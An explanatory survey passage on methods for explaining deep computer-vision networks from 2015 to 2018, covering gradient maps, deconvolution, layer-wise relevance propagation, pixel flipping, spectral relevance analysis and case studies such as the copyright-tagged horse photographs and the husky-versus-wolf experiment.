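# Explaining deep networks in computer vision, 2015 to 2018: methods and their use on images, text, speech, biomedical signals and games

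## What deep vision networks compute and what it means to explain them

A deep network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. It learns its numerical settings, called weights, from examples. In computer vision the usual kind is the convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over an image in successive layers and outputs one number for each class of object it was trained to recognize. These networks became very accurate after 2012, but reading their millions of weights reveals almost nothing about why a network classified one photograph as a boat and another as a bus. Explaining a network means accounting for such results. Some methods show which parts of an input led to the output, and others show what the units inside the network (single filters or neurons) respond to. Researchers tried most of these methods on image classifiers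 first, then applied them to text, speech, biomedical recordings and game-playing programs.

### From pixels to class scores

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network that is a convenient example because it is small by later standards and the paper gives all its sizes. Its input is a colour photograph cropped to 224 by 224 pixels and represented as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 147 weights, 7 by 7 for each colour. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. Each filter's results over the whole image form a grid called a feature map, so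 the first layer produces 96 feature maps.

Two further steps complete the layer. Rectification replaces every negative number with zero (the function $\max(x,0)$, known as ReLU). Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which shrinks each map to 55 by 55. There is also a step that evens out contrast between the maps. The next layer repeats the procedure with the feature maps in place of the colours. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, write the general convolutional layer as

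$$c_{i,j,o}(f)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{h}\sum_{w}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\theta_{h,w,u,o}\; f_{\,r i+h,\; r j+w,\; u}\Big)$$

where $f$ is the stack of $N$ maps from the layer below, $\theta$ holds the weights of filter number $o$, $h$ and $w$ run over the filter's height and width, $r$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the rectification.

After five such layers, Zeiler and Fergus's network has 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below, turn these into a score $S_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax then converts the scores to probabilities by $P_c=\exp S_c/\sum_k \exp S_k$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the score rather than the probability because the probability of a class can go up just because the scores of the other classes go down.

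Zeiler and Fergus trained the network's weights on 1.3 million labelled photographs. They compared the network's probabilities with the true labels and adjusted every weight in the direction that reduced the error. They made 70 passes over the data, which took about twelve days on one graphics card. Backpropagation finds the direction by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output downwards, one layer at a time. At a convolution, the backward step is another convolution with the filter flipped. At a rectification, the signal passes wherever the forward input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. At a pooling step, the signal goes entirely to the position that held the maximum.

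Training uses this calculation to adjust the weights. The same calculation can also be carried back to the image while the weights are held fixed. It then gives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ for each of the 150,528 input values, which is the rate at which the class score would change if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. A single backward pass computes all of these derivatives. Many later explanation methods use this gradient or a corrected version of it.

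### What counts as an explanation

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, defined two words that most people used interchangeably. One of them, *interpretation*, means mapping an abstract concept into a domain that a person can make sense of. The concept is typically a class, represented by a neuron in the network's top layer. People can look at images and read text, but they can't look at a neuron, and they can make little sense of a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word in a language model. Activation maximisation, which searches for the input that activates a unit most strongly, can produce an interpretation such as a picture of the network's general concept of "goose".

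Montavon and colleagues define an *explanation* as the collection of features, in the domain people can make sense of, that contributed to the decision about one example. For a photograph, the features are pixels. Each pixel's contribution is a number called an attribution, and a heatmap shows the attributions as colours over the photograph.

This distinction is close to the one between global and local accounts. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern galaxy formation, and local interpretability as knowing the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application. The kind needed depends on who is asking. In a medical example from Samek and Müller (2017), in *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine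 Learning*, a drug regulator may want to know which drugs help most across a population, while a patient wants to know which drugs they need.

Most of the methods in this history are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build interpretability into the model's structure from the start. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that post-hoc methods do not reduce accuracy, which must have mattered a lot in a field that ranked models by error rate. But because the explanation is computed separately from the prediction, it can look sensible and still be wrong about the prediction. How well an explanation reflects what the model computes is called its faithfulness.

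### Three forerunners

Gradient sensitivity is the simplest way to get a heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, $S_c(I)=w_c^{\top}I+b_c$, where the size of each weight plainly shows how much the corresponding pixel of the image $I$ matters. A deep network is nothing like linear. Close to a given image $I_0$, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient $w=\partial S_c/\partial I$ at $I_0$. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour values, and drew it as a map. Montavon and colleagues give the common variant with squares:

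$$R_i(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The maps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to outline objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, the standard competition in recognising objects in photographs, and got 46.4 per cent of locations wrong with five guesses allowed. The winner got 29.9 per cent wrong, but Simonyan and colleagues' network had never received any information about object locations.

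The scores $R_i$ add up to the squared length of the gradient, $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, not the class score $f(x)$. For example, if $f=5x_1+0.1x_2$, with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=100$, the output is 10 and all of it comes from $x_2$, yet sensitivity analysis gives $x_1$ a relevance of 25 and $x_2$ a relevance of 0.01. These values correctly describe what would happen if the inputs changed. Montavon and colleagues use the example of a car detector, where sensitivity analysis shows what makes the image more or less a car, but not the more basic matter of what makes it a car. Relevance propagation tried to answer the basic question by dividing up the score itself. Lipton raised a separate concern that a map of this kind holds only at one point and may look very different after a single pixel changes.

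Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus published a month before the gradient maps, starts from a unit in the middle of the network instead of a class score. They ran an image forward, set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and passed that one back through the network's operations in reverse. Pooling discards the position of each maximum, so they recorded these positions (the "switches") on the forward pass and put the values back there on the way down. Then they rectified the signal and applied the flipped filters, and repeated these steps until they reached the pixels. The resulting pictures showed that units in layer 2 responded to corners and edges, in layer 3 to textures such as mesh, in layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and in layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses. One layer 5 map responded strongly to a set of photographs with nothing obvious in common,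 and the reconstruction highlighted the grass behind the subjects. Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to improve an earlier network. Pictures of its first two layers revealed gaps and artefacts, so they shrank the first filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and halved the step size, which gave a more accurate classifier.

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation after deconvolution gave them no recognisable structure in the higher layers of their network, which had no pooling layers and hence no switches. Simonyan and colleagues had already shown that deconvolution and the plain gradient are the same calculation except in how they handle rectification. The plain gradient blocks the signal where the forward input was negative, deconvolution blocks it where the signal itself is negative, whatever the forward input was, and guided backpropagation blocks it in both cases. The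 table shows a single rectifying unit in three situations, with made-up numbers.

| Forward input | Signal from above | Plain gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

This drops everything that counts against the unit under study. The pictures are clean, and Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) judged them the sharpest when they compared several methods on the same photographs in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Springenberg and colleagues themselves noted that the result is not a true gradient. Looking at the pictures cannot show whether the sharper ones are also more faithful. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this a major limitation of the whole approach, because the people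 who invented a method were usually the ones who judged its visualisations.

### Why the subject grew after 2015

A convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. Samek and Müller report that later networks reduced the error to 3.57 per cent, and that a typical model has 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons. Understanding of how these networks work had not kept pace with their accuracy. Zeiler and Fergus complained in 2013 that without such understanding, the search for better models came down to trial and error.

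Samek and Müller list five reasons for wanting explanations. Explanations can help people check that a classifier works as expected before it drives a car or diagnoses a patient. They can also help people improve the classifier by adding human experience to what the error rate shows. People may learn from the classifier too, and the paper quotes the Go player Fan Hui, who said he had never seen a human play a certain move made by the program AlphaGo. Scientists may hope to find mechanisms, such as genes linked to cancer. Finally, the law may require explanations.

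Checking is the most urgent of these, and Lipton recounts a case that shows why test accuracy is not a sufficient check. Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such situations incompleteness, meaning that the people who set up the problem have not fully specified what they want. They also say that many systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because, as with sorting letters by postal code, long use has shown that the system works.

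Institutions also took up the subject. A tutorial at CVPR 2018, a leading computer vision conference, covered how to define interpretability, how important individual units are, and how to use "meaningful perturbations", changes to the input that reveal what the output depends on. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI that aimed to create "glass box" models, which a human user could follow, without losing much performance.

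The legal reason for explaining models was less certain than the machine learning literature suggested. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in 2018, would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about oneself. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited the requirement as a reason for urgency, and Samek and Müller put it on their slides. Legal scholars were much less sure. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, found only a limited "right to be informed". One reason for doubt, described in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), is that Article 22 gives people the right to human intervention, to state their view and to contest a decision,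 but the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, in the preamble. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the right is not illusory even though no single provision is called a right to explanation, because Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information".

The EU's Court of Justice has since taken a position closer to that of Selbst and Powles. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit check. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. As Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* interprets it, this means explaining the procedure and principles, not disclosing the algorithm. It is far from clear that a heatmap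 would be enough. In 2016, Lipton asked how anyone could prove that such an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

### The dispute over "interpretability"

Lipton's larger complaint was that papers kept claiming their models were interpretable without saying what they meant. He thought the word was ill-defined, which gave the claims a "quasi-scientific" character, and showed that it covered several different ideas. A model might be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each part of it has an intuitive meaning, or because its training provably arrives at a unique solution. A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. A linear model with thousands of engineered inputs has too many for a person to work through, and a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The weights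 of a linear model can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Lipton asked that anyone who claims interpretability fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state its purpose and show evidence that it serves that purpose.

Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized existing evaluations of explanations for relying on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three kinds of evaluation instead. The most demanding has real users work with the explanation on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding kind gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation. The least demanding involves no people and measures a formal proxy for explanation quality.

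The response in computer vision was partial. Montavon and colleagues did define their terms. Samek and Müller said that comparing methods requires an objective measure of heatmap quality. They used pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of attribution and records how fast the class score falls. This test involves no people, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended such tests mainly where experiments with people had already validated the proxy measure. They also allowed them for methods that were not yet mature, and heatmap methods could fairly be called immature in 2017.

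*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) acknowledges that researchers had since fixed many of the technical faults, and examines the habits that had let them arise. There was less progress on vocabulary. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls the literature "downright confusing" and criticizes review papers for still failing to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

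Since there is no agreed definition, it makes sense to judge these methods by what they found in particular cases and how those findings were checked. Ten cases follow. The first three, on horse photographs, huskies and wolves, and medical images, introduce the main ways of explaining a single prediction, and in each the main issue is whether the network used the right evidence. The fourth extends the methods to language, through models that caption images and answer questions about them. The fifth, on scene recognition, moves from single predictions to the units inside the network. The sixth uses networks with randomised weights to test the explanation methods themselves. The last four, on text, speech, biomedical recordings, and games and driving, apply the methods beyond still photographs, in several instances to data where a person cannot tell at a glance whether a heatmap looks right.

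## Horse photographs: tracing a classification back to its pixels

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. It covers 20 kinds of object, from aeroplanes to television monitors. For each kind, a classifier scores the test photographs, and the usual measure of success is average precision, which reaches 100 per cent when every photograph with the object ranks above every photograph without it. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) examined which pixels two classifiers used to recognise horses. Their average precisions on horses were close, at 80.45 and 81.60 per cent, but the better classifier, a deep network, relied on the horses, while the other relied in large part on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

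The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, a strong technique that works without a deep network. It describes tens of thousands of small patches of an image by their edges, summarises how these descriptions differ from a statistical model of typical patches, and gives the summary to a linear classifier. The deep network was a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which Bach and colleagues then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. Over all 20 classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72.12 per cent, compared with 59.99 for the Fisher model, so the near tie on horses was unusual.

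### Dividing up the class score

Relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score $f(x)$ and passes it back through the classifier one layer at a time until every pixel has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined the method by a conservation law, under which the shares in every layer add up to the same total:

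$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R_p^{(1)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

Conservation alone settles very little. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, pointed out that a method could satisfy it by giving every pixel an equal share, or by giving the whole score to the first pixel. The shares also have to reflect what happened on the forward pass. There, unit $i$ has an activation $a_i$ and contributes $z_{ik}=a_iw_{ik}$ to unit $k$ in the next layer, where $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. On the way back, unit $k$ divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to these contributions, and unit $i$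 adds up what it gets from all the units it feeds:

$$R_i=\sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_h z_{hk}}\,R_k$$

For example, a unit might have three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2, and receive a relevance of 2 from above. The contributions also sum to 2, so the plain rule passes down 3, 1 and −2. The first input gets more relevance than the unit received, but the third input's negative share keeps the total at 2.

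This goes wrong when the contributions nearly cancel. If the third one were −3.99, the sum would be 0.01 and the same relevance of 2 would turn into shares of 600, 200 and −798. These still add up to 2, but they would swamp everything else in the heatmap. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a constant $\epsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i=\sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_h z_{hk}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_h z_{hk}\right)}\,R_k$$

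With $\epsilon=1$, the original unit passes down 2, 0.67 and −1.33. These add up to 1.33, so a third of the relevance has disappeared. The alpha-beta rule avoids the loss by handling positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$ separately:

$$R_i=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_h z_{hk}^{+}}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ik}^{-}}{\sum_h z_{hk}^{-}}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

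The terms in each denominator can no longer cancel out, and the condition on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ preserves the total relevance as long as the unit has inputs of both signs. Some papers equivalently write a plus sign before $\beta$ and give it a negative value. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ ignores negative contributions. The table gives the results for both units, each with a relevance of 2.

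| Rule | Contributions 3, 1, −2 | Contributions 3, 1, −3.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3, 1, −2 | 600, 200, −798 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=1$ | 2, 0.67, −1.33 | 5.94, 1.98, −7.90 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1,\beta=0$ | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2,\beta=1$ | 3, 1, −2 | 3, 1, −2 |

For the first unit, the last row matches the plain rule only because of the numbers chosen. For the second unit, the epsilon rule keeps the shares small but loses almost all the relevance, since the shares add up to only 0.02.

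Relevance passes through a rectification unchanged, and at a max pooling step it follows the same path as the gradient. In the Fisher model, relevance goes from the linear classifier to the summary of the image, then to the individual patches, and finally in equal parts to the pixels of each patch. This equal division makes the Fisher heatmaps coarser than those of the network. Bach and colleagues used the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=100$ for the Fisher model because it gave the best heatmaps in their tests, even though it breaks the conservation law on which they had based the method.

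### The copyright tag

For a typical horse photograph, the network's heatmap was concentrated on the animal. The Fisher model's heatmap put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. Average heatmaps for the class showed the same focus on that corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, re-examined the two classifiers and found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The tags appeared in both the training and the test images, so they helped the Fisher model in the test too. Many of the other horse photographs came from riding competitions, and in those the model relied on hurdles and obstacles.

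The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers now use the name for a model that gets the right answer from a spurious cue.

A heatmap might be wrong about what a classifier relied on, but the influence of a tag is easy to test by editing the image. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction and heatmap hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher model classified the picture as a horse. These were demonstrations on individual photographs, but they are strong evidence that the Fisher model relied on the tag, because the result does not depend on relevance propagation being correct.

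Why the network ignored the tag is less clear. Bach and colleagues attributed this to the network's accuracy, which removed the need for context, and to its deep structure, which favours combinations of image features over low-level ones such as copyright text. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave more weight to the training data. ImageNet is much larger and more varied than PASCAL VOC, and its classes include zebras and sorrel horses, so the network had good filters for horses before it was trained on any PASCAL photographs. The Fisher model was trained only on the PASCAL photographs. It also summarised separate areas of each image, which made it easy to learn a cue that always appeared in the same corner.

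The network also worked with less detail. Its images were at most 256 pixels long, compared with 480 for the Fisher model, and its heatmaps came from a central crop that cut off about 14 pixels at each edge. It may therefore have had trouble detecting small print near a corner. Because the study compared two complete systems, it can't show that depth alone protects a classifier from spurious cues.

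### Boats, sheep and the use of context

The boat results were also fairly close, at 70.88 per cent for the Fisher model and 77.20 per cent for the network. The network's relevance followed the outlines of the boats, while most of the Fisher model's relevance fell on the water below them. In the Fisher model, a boat could even count against the class "boat" because it hid part of the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the network still found evidence for a boat in the wreck's outline, but the Fisher model found strong evidence against one and predicted an aeroplane.

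Unlike a copyright tag, water is a sensible cue for a boat, because boats are usually on water. A person who sees a blurred white shape on a lake will reasonably guess that it is a boat. But a classifier that relies on water will fail on a boat in a dry dock, and this failure will not show up in a test set with few boats on land.

The network scored 74.04 per cent on sheep, and the Fisher model scored 49.58. In two example photographs, the Fisher model relied on the texture of the wool and treated the grass as evidence for a sheep and a human face as evidence against one. The network relied on the animal's contour. Bach and colleagues concluded that the network did better mainly because it could model shape. That is plausible, but heatmaps for two photographs cannot establish it. A direct test would change the contours or the wool and measure how the scores changed.

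They measured the use of context more systematically with the bounding boxes that come with PASCAL VOC, which are rectangles drawn around each object. For each image they compared the average relevance of a pixel outside the box with that of a pixel inside it:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}$$

$P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, and Lapuschkin and colleagues count only pixels with positive relevance. A ratio of 1 means an average background pixel matters as much as an average object pixel. The Fisher model generally had higher ratios than the network. Its highest ratios were for boats and aeroplanes, where it used water and sky. It also relied heavily on context for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which tend to appear together in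 pictures of rooms. The network's ratios were low for aeroplanes, birds, sheep, dogs, cars, cats and television monitors.

The measure is rough. The box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky, so the measure counts some context as part of the object. A low ratio also doesn't mean that the classifier has learned the right thing. The Fisher model had a low ratio for sheep because wool lies inside the box, but it still detected sheep poorly.

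Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2017) found a cue of this kind on the object itself. In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, they applied relevance propagation to networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. Laughing counted against the class "over 60", presumably because few of the older people in the training photographs were laughing. A bounding box around the face would not have exposed this, and neither would a quick look at a heatmap, since the mouth is a reasonable place to look for signs of age.

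### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

Bach and colleagues had presented relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many rules could satisfy, and the choice among the rules was largely a matter of what worked. Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to derive the rules from calculus. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear function. Montavon and colleagues choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input similar to the image $x$ for which the class score is zero. For a classifier that detects buildings, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The score then becomes a sum over pixels,

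$$f(x)=\sum_p \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{x=\tilde{x}}\,(x_p-\tilde{x}_p)}_{R_p}+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for the higher-order terms (and has nothing to do with the constant in the epsilon rule). Each pixel's relevance is the amount by which it differs from the root point, multiplied by the sensitivity of the score to that pixel.

Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each unit separately, which is much easier, and pass the results down from layer to layer. The unit from the table shows how this leads to a rule. Its inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, and we assume that its bias, the constant a unit adds to its sum, is zero. Its output and relevance are then both 2. Shrinking the inputs that make positive contributions until the output is zero gives a root point. Here that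 means halving them, since 1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 0. The positive contributions fall by 1.5 and 0.5 and the negative one doesn't change, so the relevances are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. This is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which Montavon and colleagues call the $z^+$ rule.

The same procedure gives other rules for inputs with a different range. The rule for pixels, which have a smallest and largest possible value, includes both limits. Montavon and colleagues proved that, for networks with one layer of rectified units and no positive biases, these rules conserve relevance and never make it negative. They also tested the rules on a small network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The deep Taylor heatmaps conserved the output as predicted, while an ordinary Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of it.

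Extending the argument to many layers also requires assuming that a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, objected both to this assumption and to the way the method chooses root points. A network of rectified units is linear only within separate regions of its input space, and the first-order expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, which the method does not ensure. They tested four rules on 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network, and every rule produced some root points outside the correct region. The gradient can change completely between regions, so the error has no upper limit.

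Their other objection is that the method has a problem whether or not the root points vary with the input. If the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to a form of gradient times input, a simpler method that the medical imaging case covers. This would defeat much of the purpose of deep Taylor decomposition, which was supposed to be more stable than the gradient. If the root points do vary, the result depends on how they vary, and a suitable choice can justify any heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf also found no principled way to choose between the rules. They quote later advice from Montavon and colleagues to ask the user "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him", which is not a mathematical criterion.

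These objections seriously weaken the claim that relevance propagation is reliable because it has a theoretical foundation, but they weaken the horse result much less. The Fisher heatmaps came from the epsilon rule, not the $z^+$ rule, and in any case the evidence that the model relied on the tag comes from removing the tag and adding it elsewhere. The $z^+$ rule also has a practical problem, covered with the randomisation tests in a later section: its heatmaps can stay the same when the deeper layers of the network change.

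### Pixel flipping

Most heatmaps do not highlight something as easy to remove as a copyright tag. Pixel flipping, the removal test that Samek and Müller used, applies the same idea to any heatmap. Bach and colleagues introduced the test along with relevance propagation and used it on handwritten digits, where they could flip pixels between black and white. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended it to colour photographs by replacing small square regions with random values.

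The procedure ranks the regions of an image from most to least relevant and replaces them in that order. If $x^{(0)}$ is the original image and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the measure is the area over the perturbation curve, which is larger the faster the score falls:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big)\right\rangle$$

$L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over all the images. Suppose a score of 10 falls to 6 after one replacement and to 4 after two. The drops from the original score are 0, 4 and 6, and their average is 3.3. With a worse heatmap, the score might fall from 10 to 9 and then to 7, which gives an average of 1.3.

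Samek and colleagues compared relevance propagation with gradient sensitivity and deconvolution on 5,040 images from each of ImageNet, SUN397 and MIT Places. The last two collections contain photographs of scenes rather than single objects. The researchers replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, about 15.7 per cent of each image, with random values and averaged the results over ten runs. Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. On SUN397, gradient sensitivity did worse than choosing regions at random.

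They attributed this last result to the SUN397 classifier having been trained on MIT Places, which made its gradients unreliable on unfamiliar images. The better sensitivity results on MIT Places fit this explanation. The test has a related weakness, because a photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is also unlike the training images. The score may fall because important information has gone or because the classifier handles noisy images badly, and pixel flipping doesn't show which. Later researchers tried to separate the two causes by retraining the classifier on the altered images.

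Another reason for caution is that Samek and colleagues included the inventors of relevance propagation, although they used other researchers' trained classifiers unchanged and kept the rules' original settings. Gradient sensitivity concerns small changes to the image, so a poor result on this test mostly confirms that it measures something different from what the test measures. Samek and colleagues also found that the heatmap files from relevance propagation compressed best, which is a sign of less noise but not of greater faithfulness.

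Bach and colleagues adapted the test for the Fisher model before drawing conclusions from its heatmaps. Random pixels can create strong edges, which a classifier built on edges might count as evidence, so they replaced the descriptions of patches instead. They replaced 10,000 of the roughly 69,000 descriptions in each image, starting with the most relevant, and the score fell faster than it did with a random order. Beating a random order is a weak test, but it shows that the heatmaps contained real information about the model.

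### Finding spurious cues across a whole data set

Someone found the copyright tag by looking closely at a heatmap. Doing this for thousands of photographs isn't practical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks them all to the same small size and links each one to those most similar to it. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are distinct. A person then looks at examples from each group to see what the classifier relied on.

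SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher model's horse class. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differed between the two formats. SpRAy therefore seems to work best for cues that stay in one place, and a spurious cue that moves around the image might not form a group at all.

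SpRAy also revealed a spurious cue in the deep network, which did not rely on the copyright tag. The network needed square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the empty margins of each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane. Filling the margins differently strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

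*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes a version of SpRAy for larger data sets that draws the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map, so that unusual groups are easier to spot. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes a test on handwritten digits in which half the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. This confirms that SpRAy can find a simple, known cue, but finding one that nobody has planted is harder.

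Relevance propagation needed new rules for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many vision models. A transformer multiplies activations by attention weights that also depend on the input, so this step has no fixed weight from which to calculate a contribution. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treated the attention weights as constants when propagating relevance backward. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules that pass relevance through the attention weights as well.

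Earlier training on ImageNet probably helped the network in the horse study to ignore the tag, but pretraining can also introduce spurious cues. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from images without labels and then serve as the basis for other classifiers. They found that spurious cues were widespread in these models, and that classifiers built on them lost accuracy when the data changed in plausible ways.

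## Huskies and wolves: explaining a prediction by altering the image

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether explanations would help people notice a spurious cue. They planted the cue deliberately, whereas the copyright tag got into the horse photographs by accident. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and took its inputs from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

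The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations, which showed only the regions that contributed most to each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

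Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change is large, but there was no control group, so some of it may have come from seeing the same ten pictures again, or from taking the repeated question as a hint that the first answer missed something. Snow is also easy to name once it is highlighted, so the result may not carry over to subtler cues. The study shows that explanations can help technically trained people spot an obvious flaw, but it provides little evidence of how often the explanations are right, because Ribeiro and colleagues already knew what this classifier was doing.

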